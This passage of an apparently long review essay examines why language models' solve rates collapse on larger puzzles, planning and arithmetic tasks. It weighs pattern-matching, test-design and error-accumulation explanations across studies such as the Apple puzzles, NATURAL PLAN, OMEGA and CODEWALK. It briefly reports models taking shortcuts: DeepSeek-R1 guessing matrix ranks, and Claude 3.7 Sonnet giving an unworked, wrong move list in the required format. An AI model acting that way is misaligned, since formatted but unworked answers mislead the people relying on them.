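Utsho and colleagues argue that if models perform genuine algorithmic reasoning, solve rates should fall gradually as problems grow. If models instead match patterns, solve rates should fall abruptly and skill at one puzzle should not transfer to another. Together with the Apple results, these predictions would suggest that models match patterns. Critics dispute the prediction of a gradual fall and what the Apple results show.

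1. A system that has learned a general procedure gets worse only gradually as problems grow, because the procedure stays the same. **(Disputed)**
2. The solve rates of language models fall abruptly to almost nothing within a narrow range of sizes.
3. A model that fails to write out a complete and correct answer has failed to plan. **(Disputed)**
4. Therefore these models have not learned a general procedure, and they solve small problems by narrower means, such as familiar patterns.

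The puzzle experiments assume, but do not test, the first premise, that solve rates fall gently when a system follows the right procedure but sometimes makes mistakes. To test it, researchers would need to plot the solve rates of a system known to work this way. Utsho and colleagues give a reason to doubt the premise. In describing their puzzles, they estimate the chance of a correct solution as the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. This estimate can fall steeply as the number of steps grows, even if the method stays the same.

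The argument is stronger when it rests on evidence other than the shape of the curve, because it then does not depend on how quickly a good reasoner's solve rate should fall. If a model follows one procedure throughout, it is hard to explain why it makes early mistakes on a 12-disk tower in moves it gets right with ten disks. It is also hard to explain the gap between its results on ordinary and disguised Blocksworld, where the size stays the same and only the words change.

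The third premise matters most for puzzles with long solutions. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that failures in the Apple tests came from output limits and unsolvable puzzles rather than from a limit of reasoning. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles and answered that the models went wrong long before they reached the output limit. On the eight-disk tower, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. In a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, it came as early as move 4.

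That reply shows that the mistakes were real, but not that the models lacked a procedure. If models fail at the same size even when given the algorithm, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiment, we can't infer from their failure without it whether they knew it. A model that knows the method but can't carry it out reliably for hundreds of moves would be expected to produce both results.

Defenders of the view can reply that carrying out a procedure is part of reasoning. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a series of valid steps from the start to the goal. On that definition, the third premise is true by stipulation, and the experiments do show that reasoning breaks down at larger problem sizes. But they then support only the narrower conclusion that the models' reasoning is unreliable over long series of steps, which is a serious limit for anyone who wants to use them for planning.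 They do not show that the models get by on familiar patterns.

### Calculating less and guessing more

Problems with short answers avoid much of this dispute. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 generators of mathematics problems with adjustable difficulty and tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on 100 problems per level. The answers are usually just a number or a short expression, but solve rates still fell from high levels towards zero as difficulty rose.

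The researchers closely examined one kind of problem, finding the rank of a matrix (the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others chosen). The standard method, Gaussian elimination, uses simple arithmetic and works on a matrix of any size, and the answer is always a single whole number. Finding the rank is therefore a good test of whether a model applies the procedure it has presumably learned.

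Sun and colleagues split the working behind R1's wrong answers at the line breaks and had o4-mini label each piece as a calculation, a guess about the final answer, or something else. Calculation made up about 65% of the working on the smallest matrices but less than 40% on the largest, where guesses filled much of the gap. The calculations that remained were more accurate on the larger matrices. As the work grew, R1 did less of the arithmetic and guessed the answer more often, rather than simply making more arithmetic slips.

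This is some of the best evidence for the view, because it shows a model relying less on a procedure as the problem grows, even though the task doesn't require a long answer. But it covers only one model and one kind of problem, it leaves out the working behind correct answers, and another language model assigned the labels. A model may also guess because the full calculation is long, even if it is able to do it. Sun and colleagues describe R1 as reluctant to spend effort on systematic calculation.

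The researchers also tested whether more attempts would help. On problems about distributing letters among containers, models that made up to 32 attempts solved nearly every easy problem at least once, but they solved none at the sixth level. If each attempt had even a 1% chance of success, 32 attempts would produce at least one correct answer on about 28% of problems, so bad luck alone does not explain the failures. The problem was not enormous either, since a program that stores intermediate results needs to track only 36 of them in the researchers' example.

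Sun and colleagues came closest to testing the premise that a learned procedure carries over to larger problems. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on easy problems, then gave it harder ones of the same kind. On logic grids, training raised the model's solve rate by 61 percentage points at the sizes it had practised and by 53 points on larger grids, so most of the gain transferred. On finding the greatest common factor of two numbers, training at the two easiest levels raised its solve rate at the third from 6% to 10%. Its solve rate at the fifth level stayed at 3%, even after training on all four easier levels.

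## The view that the test produces much of the drop

A solve rate depends on the test as well as the model. A sound plan can count as wrong because the answer key is faulty, and a model can fail because a puzzle has no solution or because it reaches an output limit before it finishes. Critics have found all of these faults in well-known planning benchmarks. But a fault can explain why solve rates fall as problems grow only if it affects large instances more than small ones.

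### A 93-point gap on the same trips

In the 2026 revision of their paper, La Malfa and colleagues report how well newer models did on NATURAL PLAN when the models had to write the plans themselves.

| Model | Trips | Meetings | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.3% | 85.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 84.4% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 24% | 88% |

Each score is an average over three runs of 50 problems, so GPT-5.4's 5.3% on trip planning means it succeeded in 8 of 150 attempts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well on meeting planning but were 93 points apart on trip planning.

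La Malfa and colleagues inspected the problems by hand after seeing good scores on calendar problems and poor scores on trip problems. They found that some calendar problems have several valid answers, although the answer key lists only one. On trip problems, the key counts a flight day toward both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only toward the departure city. The researchers call the key ambiguous on this point and note that its rule can be unrealistic for long journeys.

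Whether this is a fault in the test is debatable. The requested stays fit into the trip only if flight days count twice, so a careful solver could work out the rule from the numbers. Gemini 3 Flash evidently applied it nearly every time. But the score does not distinguish missing an unstated convention from failing to find a workable order of cities.

La Malfa and colleagues describe the miscounting for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, not for GPT-5.4, so applying it to the 5.3% is an inference. Another of their results supports that inference. When a classical planner did the search, GPT-5.4 still solved only 3.3% of trips, so the failures probably came from how it described the problem to the planner, which is where a misread rule would appear. On PlanBench, the same method raised GPT-5.4's solve rates to between 90% and 100%.

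There is also some evidence that GPT-5.4 was the weaker planner in these tests. Without the classical planner, it solved 21.3% of the problems in Depots, a PlanBench domain with no flight days to miscount, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 99.2%. Counting the days in GPT-5.4's rejected itineraries would show whether they were rejected because it miscounted flight days.

The scoring also adds some uncertainty. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each plan matched the stored answer. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the highest and lowest scores differed by 12 points on meetings, 5.2 on calendars and 2 on trips. Inconsistent judging could therefore produce a difference of a few points on meetings, but it cannot explain a 93-point gap on trips. Repeated judging would not reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

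### Why a miscounted day lowers the whole curve

A plan that counts each flight day toward only one city will exceed the length of every trip in the set by one day per flight, which is two days for three cities and nine days for ten. Reordering the cities cannot fix this, so a three-city plan with this error is as certain to fail as a ten-city plan.

Suppose a model miscounts on the same share q of trips at every size, and would solve a share s(N) of N-city trips if it counted correctly. Its measured solve rate is then (1 − q) × s(N). If q is 0.9 and s(N) falls from 90% at three cities to 10% at ten, the measured rate falls from 9% to 1%, so the miscounting makes the curve lower and flatter. Miscounting could produce a steep drop only if it happened more often on longer trips. It might instead happen less often on them, because the nine surplus days in a ten-city trip are harder to overlook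 than the two in a three-city trip.

Miscounting is a poor explanation for the 2024 curves. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved more than 39% of the trips with three to nine cities, so it must have counted correctly on at least the ones it solved, but it solved fewer than 5% of the ten-city trips.

The new trip scores are averages over all sizes, so they do not directly show how solve rates change with size. But Gemini 3 Flash's average of 98.4% is too high for its solve rate to have fallen much. If an eighth of the problems had ten cities, as in the full set, and all of its failures were on those, it would still have solved about 87% of the ten-city problems.

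When problems have several valid answers, grading against a single stored answer could exaggerate or hide the drop. More attendees leave fewer free slots in a calendar, so the smallest calendar problems probably have the most valid answers. Rejecting some of them would lower scores at small sizes and hide part of the decline. In meeting planning, more friends probably mean more ways to reach the same number of meetings, so the grading would reject more good plans at larger sizes and exaggerate the drop.

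### River crossings with no solution

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known criticism of the Apple puzzles. Its listed first author, "C. Opus", is Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. The Decoder reported that the paper was a joke, but it circulated widely, and its points can be checked either way.

The criticism of the River Crossing test is plainly right. The Apple researchers used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles. Five pairs of actors and agents can cross with that boat, but six or more cannot. Any answer to an unsolvable puzzle counted as a failure, even a correct statement that it had no solution. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 positions. A program could have searched them all in a moment and shown that the puzzle was unsolvable.

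Shojaee and colleagues responded by limiting the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They argue that the four-person boat needed for six pairs changes the puzzle too much for it to be a good test of planning. Their main finding still holds after the correction, because most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs and their solve rates had reached zero before the puzzles became impossible.

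Opus and Lawsen also say that models lost marks for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems, but they give no examples. A model that called the six-pair crossing impossible could have been right by accident, so its answer would be weak evidence that it had recognized the problem as unsolvable. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini without tools on crossings that do have solutions. It failed on all but trivial ones and confidently declared some of them logically impossible.

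*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran the river-crossing test without the impossible puzzles, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each crossing. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat that holds four people makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs row across, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. Partners never separate, so nobody breaks the rule. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings this way, but the solver only has to find one short pattern and repeat it.

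Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on the puzzles with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, where it also used the most tokens. Both puzzles are solvable and within the range that Shojaee and colleagues kept, so some of the difficulty remains after the correction. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. Because the rerun used a different model, it doesn't show whether the test contributed to Claude's failure.

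The wording of the puzzle seems to have mattered too. Chan (2025) reports in a blog post, *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, that models did much better on the three-pair crossing when the prompt used its familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when it referred to actors and agents. The unusual wording may therefore have lowered the scores. But Chan also saw Claude models give the right answer when their working had not reached it, which suggests that they remembered a solution. Chan, who is otherwise critical of the Apple paper, considers this the best argument in its favour.

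### How many tokens a tower takes

Opus and Lawsen also argue that models failed on larger towers because the answers did not fit within the token limit, which was 64,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They assume that a model must rewrite the full list of moves at every step, at about five tokens per move. A tower of n disks would then take about 5 × (2<sup>n</sup> − 1)<sup>2</sup> tokens.

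Under the Apple prompt, the model must give one complete list of moves in its final answer, plus one for each solution it considers in its working. The length of each list is proportional to the number of moves, not to its square. Khan and colleagues estimate that each move takes about eight tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list, at 8 per move | Tokens by Opus and Lawsen's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
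| 7 | 127 | 1,016 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 335 million |

The squared formula also conflicts with the models' results. By that formula, an eight-disk answer would need five times DeepSeek-R1's token limit, yet R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. The formula allows only six disks within 64,000 tokens, not the seven or eight that Opus and Lawsen say it does.

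At an estimated eight tokens per move, the answer exceeds the token limit at 13 disks. The models Apple tested began failing much earlier, although Khan and colleagues say that the failures match this point. According to Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Claude solved less than 80% of the seven-disk towers and almost none with eight disks. An eight-disk list of moves takes about 2,000 tokens. Even with 20,000 tokens of working, the upper end of the range Khan and colleagues cite for moderately complex puzzles, the total would be about a third of the limit.

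The token limit may still have affected the largest tower in the revised study. With 12 disks, writing the full list of moves in both the working and the answer would take 65,520 tokens, just over the limit. This makes the 12-disk result hard to interpret, but the limit does not explain a collapse at eight disks.

### Stopping early by choice

A model can also stop well short of the limit because it treats the task as too long to finish. When Chan repeated the tower experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this from nine disks upward. It responded that the solution would take too many tokens to write by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves in the requested format without working it out. A scoring program checks only the list, so the correct algorithm earns no credit.

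This would explain why the models' working got shorter on the hardest puzzles. Chan suggests that the cause is training on mathematics and coding problems, where working through hundreds of steps of an algorithm by hand is rarely a good approach.

Answer length explains the drop best from nine disks upward, but Claude's success rate had already collapsed at eight. To test what happens when the model doesn't have to write a long answer, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request began where the previous moves ended. They tried towers of three to ten disks, ten times each. Success still fell as disks were added, and the model failed consistently from about eight. It also used fewer tokens per request on the largest towers, even though each request called for only a short answer.

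This is good evidence that output length was not the whole problem. However, the new procedure has its own weakness, because a model that starts in the middle of the solution must first work out from the position which part of the standard pattern comes next, instead of following the pattern from the beginning. One wrong move in any request still ruins the whole attempt.

In a second version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves, and they began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Since the model succeeds well beyond four disks with the ordinary prompt, this arrangement must have added difficulties that the puzzle itself does not have.

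### Asking for a program instead of the moves

Opus and Lawsen tried to separate knowing the solution from writing it out. They asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. They report very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with answers under 5,000 tokens. They ran only a few trials and give no exact scores.

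The result shows that these models could write a program that solves a tower of any size, which contradicts the claim that they knew only how to handle small towers. It is weaker evidence about planning in general, because the program is a standard exercise for programming students. Shojaee and colleagues barred tools because solutions to all four puzzles are well established and probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the problem.

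River Crossing is a better test of this objection when the puzzle is too large for a simple search program. With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved the crossings with two to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searched the possible positions. Without tools, o4-mini had failed the five-pair puzzle. Khan and colleagues then tried 20 pairs with a boat for four, which required a better strategy. GPT-4o settled on a faulty strategy and submitted an invalid plan. o4-mini also started with a faulty strategy, but it simulated the crossing, found the error and solved the puzzle by moving people in pairs instead.

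These were individual conversations, not a measured solve rate, and the 20-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests because the boat holds four. The five-pair comparison is more informative because the puzzle stayed the same and only the tools changed. It shows that o4-mini could set up the problem correctly and failed because it tried to search in text. Whether withholding tools is a fault in the test depends on what the test is for. Performance without a code interpreter matters to a researcher who wants to know what the model can work out by itself, but it matters little to a company that uses the model with one.

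### A collapse made of timeouts

Limits on time and output clearly caused a collapse in at least one case. *CODEWALK* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of coding tasks. Each task's size, N, is the number of existing problems that a program combined to make it. In one of the benchmark's four settings, N functions pass their results to each other, and the model must choose one of seven labels for how the running time grows with the input. The model has no tools and must answer within 4,096 tokens and 300 seconds. There are 80 tasks at each size.

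| Functions in the chain (N) | Qwen3.5-9B | Kimi-K3 | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 63.8% | 68.8% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 48.8% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 38.8% | 35.0% |

Almost all the failures of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, from N = 2 onward were timeouts, so its low scores after a second function is added do not establish that it lost the ability altogether. The scores were below the 14% or so expected from random guessing among seven labels, which also suggests that the model often failed to give an answer. The timeouts show that it needed a higher limit, but they do not show how often it would have been right with one.

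The two larger models stayed within the limits at every size, so cut-off answers do not explain their decline. Errors in the answer key might explain a little of it, because Fang and colleagues derive each chain's label from human labels for its individual functions, and a longer chain is more likely to include a mislabeled function.

Such labels can be unreliable, as the researchers found in another setting, where the model decides whether two programs always give the same results. They ran the code to check labels that three human reviewers had assigned, and confirmed 994 of the 1,342 pairs labelled equivalent but only 159 of the 852 labelled different. Some of the unconfirmed labels may still be right, because a test can miss the one input on which two programs differ. The researchers rejected a second collection because most of the sampled pairs labelled equivalent gave different results.

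After this screening, GPT-5.6-Sol's solve rate still fell from 98.8% on single pairs to 72.3% on chains of ten. Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 79.1% to 10.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If its verdicts were at least as accurate as guesses, it gave one on at most about 22% of the longest tasks. Fang and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong because runs without one are concentrated on the hardest tasks, so excluding them would inflate the score.

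Loose scoring can also hide part of a drop. In a third setting, models add the annotations that a proof checker called Verus needs to verify a program. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 94% of the tasks with one function, 35% with three and none with ten. At ten functions, Verus accepted 19 of the model's 100 answers, but all 19 had left out required parts of the specification. Scoring by Verus alone would have given 19% instead of zero. The limit of ten repair rounds may also explain some of the decline, because all the failed proofs that the researchers analysed, on tasks with two and three functions, had used all ten rounds.

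### Checks that can separate the explanations

Researchers can measure how much an answer key contributes to a drop by running a plan checker on plans they have already collected and comparing its solve rate with the exact-match rate at each problem size. The difference is the share of all plans that are valid but don't match the key. If that share grows with the number of friends or attendees, exact-match scoring is making the drop steeper.

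A checker has to apply some rule for counting flight days, so it can't settle how they should be counted. The prompt should state the rule, as Hou and Tang's rewritten trips do. Running the same model with and without the sentence that states it, and reporting the results by number of cities, would show how much of a low score comes from miscounting. If the solve rate still falls with more cities when the prompt states the rule, that decline needs another explanation.

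Designers can prove that an instance is solvable by finding a solution before they include it in the test. Fang and colleagues require a reference solution that passes the same check as the model's answer, although in the running-time setting this still depends on the human labels. Impossible instances can also be useful if designers count "no solution" as the right answer and report those results separately.

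Finally, benchmarks should report cut-off answers separately. The lowest possible solve rate counts them all as wrong, and the highest counts them all as right. For Qwen3.5-9B on chains of two functions, that range runs from 3.8% to close to 100%, so the result is almost useless as a measure of how well the model can judge running time. Rerunning the unfinished tasks with a higher limit would narrow the range. A count of cut-off answers would still miss the ones Chan found, in which Claude gave the correct algorithm and then a careless list of moves. Those answers were complete and in the right format, so someone has to read the model's output to find them.

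## The view that small errors accumulate under all-or-nothing scoring

A longer plan gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and under all-or-nothing scoring one mistake is enough to fail. A model that knows the right method and carries out each step almost perfectly, on large problems as well as small ones, may still get most long plans wrong. These rare errors may be enough to explain a steep drop in solve rates.

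### The basic law

Suppose a plan has L steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened at the other steps. The chance that the whole plan is correct is then p<sup>L</sup>. A model that is 99% reliable at each step completes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula to find the length at which success falls to a chosen level. For 50%, the length is ln 2 / (−ln p).

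| Chance of getting a step right (p) | Length at which half of the plans succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 steps |
| 0.99 | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps |

Making errors ten times rarer makes the 50% length about ten times longer. A gain in p from 99% to 99.9% is small on a test of single steps, but it raises the 50% length from 69 steps to nearly 700. The derivation assumes that errors are independent, p stays constant throughout the plan, and the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and their experiments show that p does not stay constant.

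### Why a smooth decline looks like a cliff

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves for n disks, so the law gives a solve rate for each size.

| Disks | Moves | Solve rate at p = 0.99 | Solve rate at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

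In the 99% column, the solve rate falls smoothly by 1% of its value with each move, but when plotted against the number of disks, it drops from 73% to 8% over three disks. Each extra disk about doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the solve rate. The model has the same method and the same reliability at every size, so the claim that a genuine reasoner's solve rate should fall only gradually does not hold for this puzzle.

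Some results from Apple's puzzle experiments fit the law. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that rate it would solve about 43% of the seven-disk towers and 3% of the nine-disk ones. With 25 samples, a true rate of 3% would produce no successes about four times in ten, so R1's failure at nine disks is unsurprising.

The position of the first error fits this view less well. Shojaee and colleagues reported that on eight-disk towers it typically came around move 40 or 50. If half of the attempts had failed by move 45, the error rate would be about 1.5% per move, and a model with that rate would solve only 62% of the five-disk towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Unless Claude's first errors came much later than typical, it must have had a higher error rate per move on the larger tower.

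Differences between puzzles are harder to explain with the law. A 95% solve rate on the five-disk tower requires an error rate of about 0.2% per move. A 5% solve rate on the 11-move river crossing that Claude failed requires about 24%, which is hardly a small error. Each crossing was far harder for Claude than each disk move, and the law doesn't explain why, because it takes the error rate as given.

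*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* uses the law to explain why small models trained on puzzles learned Blocks World far better than the rest. In the paper's Blocks World puzzles, the number of moves grows in proportion to size, so errors accumulate slowly. The best model solved 81% of Blocks World problems that were larger than any in its training, but it could solve the Tower of Hanoi only with a single disk. Two disks take only three moves, too few for small errors to matter. More likely, the model never learned the method, perhaps because the training and validation sets together had only 42 Tower of Hanoi problems, compared with 549 Blocks World problems.

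### Trying the law on trips

The law is harder to test on trip planning because it is unclear what counts as a step. The simplest choice is to count each city. In the 2024 results on NATURAL PLAN, every model solved fewer than 5% of the ten-city trips. A solve rate of exactly 5% would imply a success probability per city of p = 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 0.74. The law then gives a solve rate of about 41% for three cities (0.74<sup>3</sup>) and an average of 18% over the eight trip sizes.

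Three of the five models did much better than that average. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8% of all trips but fewer than 10 of the 200 ten-city trips. Its solve rate on trips with three to nine cities was therefore more than 39%, nearly as high as the law allows for three-city trips alone. For the law to give an average of 34.8%, p would have to be about 0.84, but Gemini would then have solved about 35 of the ten-city trips. Its curve must start higher than the law allows and fall more steeply.

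One reason is that the number of options changes with each choice. The first choice has ten candidates in a ten-city trip and three in a three-city trip, while the last city in either trip is whichever one remains. The choices also depend on each other. A poor early choice can leave the traveller in a city with no flight to any remaining city, or too late for an event on a fixed date. And a single misunderstanding, such as miscounting flight days, can make the whole plan wrong.

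The law does fit if the unit is a pair of cities. Three cities make 3 pairs and ten cities make 45. If the model has to get one thing right about every pair, such as whether a direct flight connects the two cities, a solve rate of 5% at ten cities implies 82% at three and an average of 36%, close to Gemini's 34.8%. But nobody has shown that models plan trips pair by pair, and anyone who is free to choose the unit can make the law fit many curves.

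### An accuracy law for ideal models

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes this freedom by defining the number of steps formally. A problem's complexity, κ, is the smallest number of elementary operations that solves it on a fixed Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. Under the paper's accuracy law, the chance of a correct answer is e<sup>−λκ</sup>, where λ depends on the model. This equals p<sup>L</sup> with L = κ and λ = −ln p.

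Zhang and colleagues propose it as a hypothesis about an ideal reasoning model, and existing models do not follow it closely. Because κ can rarely be calculated, they tested a consequence of the hypothesis. If a model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and an unrelated one 70% of the time, it should answer both correctly 56% of the time when they appear in the same prompt. They joined mathematics questions from different subjects into 250 pairs and sampled eight answers per prompt from each of 11 models.

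The comparison used a logarithmic scale, where the two accuracies should add up. The average gap between predicted and measured results was about half the size of the average prediction for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came closest, and more than twice that size for the model furthest off, a small one trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Some of this gap is noise, because with eight answers a measured accuracy can only be a multiple of one eighth. The measure also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether models did better or worse than expected when two questions were combined.

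In another test, Zhang and colleagues made 30 versions of each of 40 questions, repeating the same operation between one and 30 times. Accuracy fell for all 11 models as the number of repetitions rose. That agrees with the law, but the researchers checked only whether accuracy fell, not whether it fell exponentially.

### The half-life of an AI agent

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to software tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, which evaluates AI models and measures a task's length by how long a human needs to complete it. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of the time a human would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half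 the time.

Under this model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds 50% of the time, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% length was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% length. Agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard implies, and their success rate fell more gradually as tasks grew longer.

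In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted a more general formula, e<sup>−(t/s)<sup>k</sup></sup>, where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

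*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow. METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose that at every task length, an agent makes errors on 1% of the steps in half of the tasks and on 10% in the other half. Across all the tasks, the error rate appears to be 5.5% at the first step but about 1% after 100 steps, because almost all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks. The apparent rate falls even though the rate within each task is constant. Zhao proves that curves like these are also compatible with error rates that rise during each task.

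### Following a plan that someone else has made

Researchers can tell whether a model's error rate changes during a task only if the steps are all alike. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had nothing to plan and needed no outside knowledge, so any failure was a mistake in carrying out the instructions.

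In the main experiment, models answered without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the attempts to contain a mistake. The accuracy of individual turns also declined as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong.

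Sinha and colleagues then tested whether a model's own mistakes caused it to make more. They replaced its earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals and measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but small models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. As the share of wrong totals rose, accuracy fell in models of every size, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

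The Qwen3 models showed no such effect when they reasoned before answering, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those totals. Reinforcement learning may also have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced the effect in models that answered directly.

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, cannot explain a steep fall in whole-plan solve rates. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a plan fails at its first error, so later errors don't matter. The solve rate depends only on how often the model gets the next step right after getting all the earlier ones right, which is the case that the error-free history represents. Self-conditioning may still matter when a model makes an error in its working that it could have corrected before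 giving its final answer.

Reasoning models could also follow much longer instructions. Sinha and colleagues searched for the most words each model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below shows the error rate that the basic law implies.

| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
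| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that researchers should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. They argue that the models in Apple's experiments had the right plan, since the models followed it for many moves before making a mistake. This is a good argument about the Tower of Hanoi, where one rule generates every move. It doesn't apply to planning a ten-city trip, where the model first has to find the plan.

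### Falling faster than the law allows

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence against a constant error rate. It tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all without tools, on tasks that repeat one simple operation N times. The tasks were replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, adding two N-digit numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum physics position by position. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

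The researchers obtained 19 curves, each for one model on one version of a task. Exponential decay, which the basic law requires, fitted them all badly. Solve rates stayed near 100% for longer than the law predicts and then fell faster. Under the basic law, doubling the length squares the solve rate, so a model that solves 90% of problems at length 50 should solve 81% at length 100 and 66% at length 200. If the logarithm of the solve rate instead fell in proportion to the square of the length, the same model would solve 66% at length 100 and 19% at length 200.

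Hou and colleagues fitted four steeper formulas, each with two adjustable numbers.

| Formula | Solve rate at length N | Curves on which it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stretched exponential | exp(−(N/N<sub>0</sub>)<sup>γ</sup>) | 14 |
| Accumulating error rate | exp(−β<sub>0</sub>Nα<sup>N−1</sup>) | 3 |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e<sup>(N−N<sub>0</sub>)/w</sup>) | 2 |
| Quadratic | exp(−aN − bN<sup>2</sup>) | 0 |

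All four formulas described the data about equally well compared with the exponential. Their estimates of the 50% length were within 15% of each other on every curve. That length ranged from 7 letters for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet to 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition. The data therefore show where each solve rate falls and that it falls faster than exponentially, but not which formula is correct or what causes the fall.

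A mixture of easy and hard problems can't produce this result, because mixing makes a curve fall more gently than an exponential, not more steeply, as the software tasks showed. So, unless longer problems were harder in some other way, the error rate per position must have risen with length. It could have risen during each answer, so that an error was more likely at position 90 than at position 10. Or errors could have been more likely at every position, including the first, in a long problem than in a short one. Both would produce the same curve of whole-answer solve rates.

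The curves would be just as steep if errors were independent of one another but more frequent in longer problems, so they do not establish Hou and colleagues' inference that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so going from 20 letters per problem to 100 lengthened the whole exchange from 200 letters to 1,000, and the extra text may have caused some of the errors. A model could also take shortcuts when a task looks tedious, as DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do when it guessed the ranks of large matrices.

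To interpret the curves, Hou and colleagues adapted a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which each position's correctness is randomly linked to every other position's. The model produces a cliff only because they assume that the links stay equally strong as the answer gets longer. With the scaling that physicists normally use, the links weaken with length and the cliff disappears. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the mechanism remains an open question.

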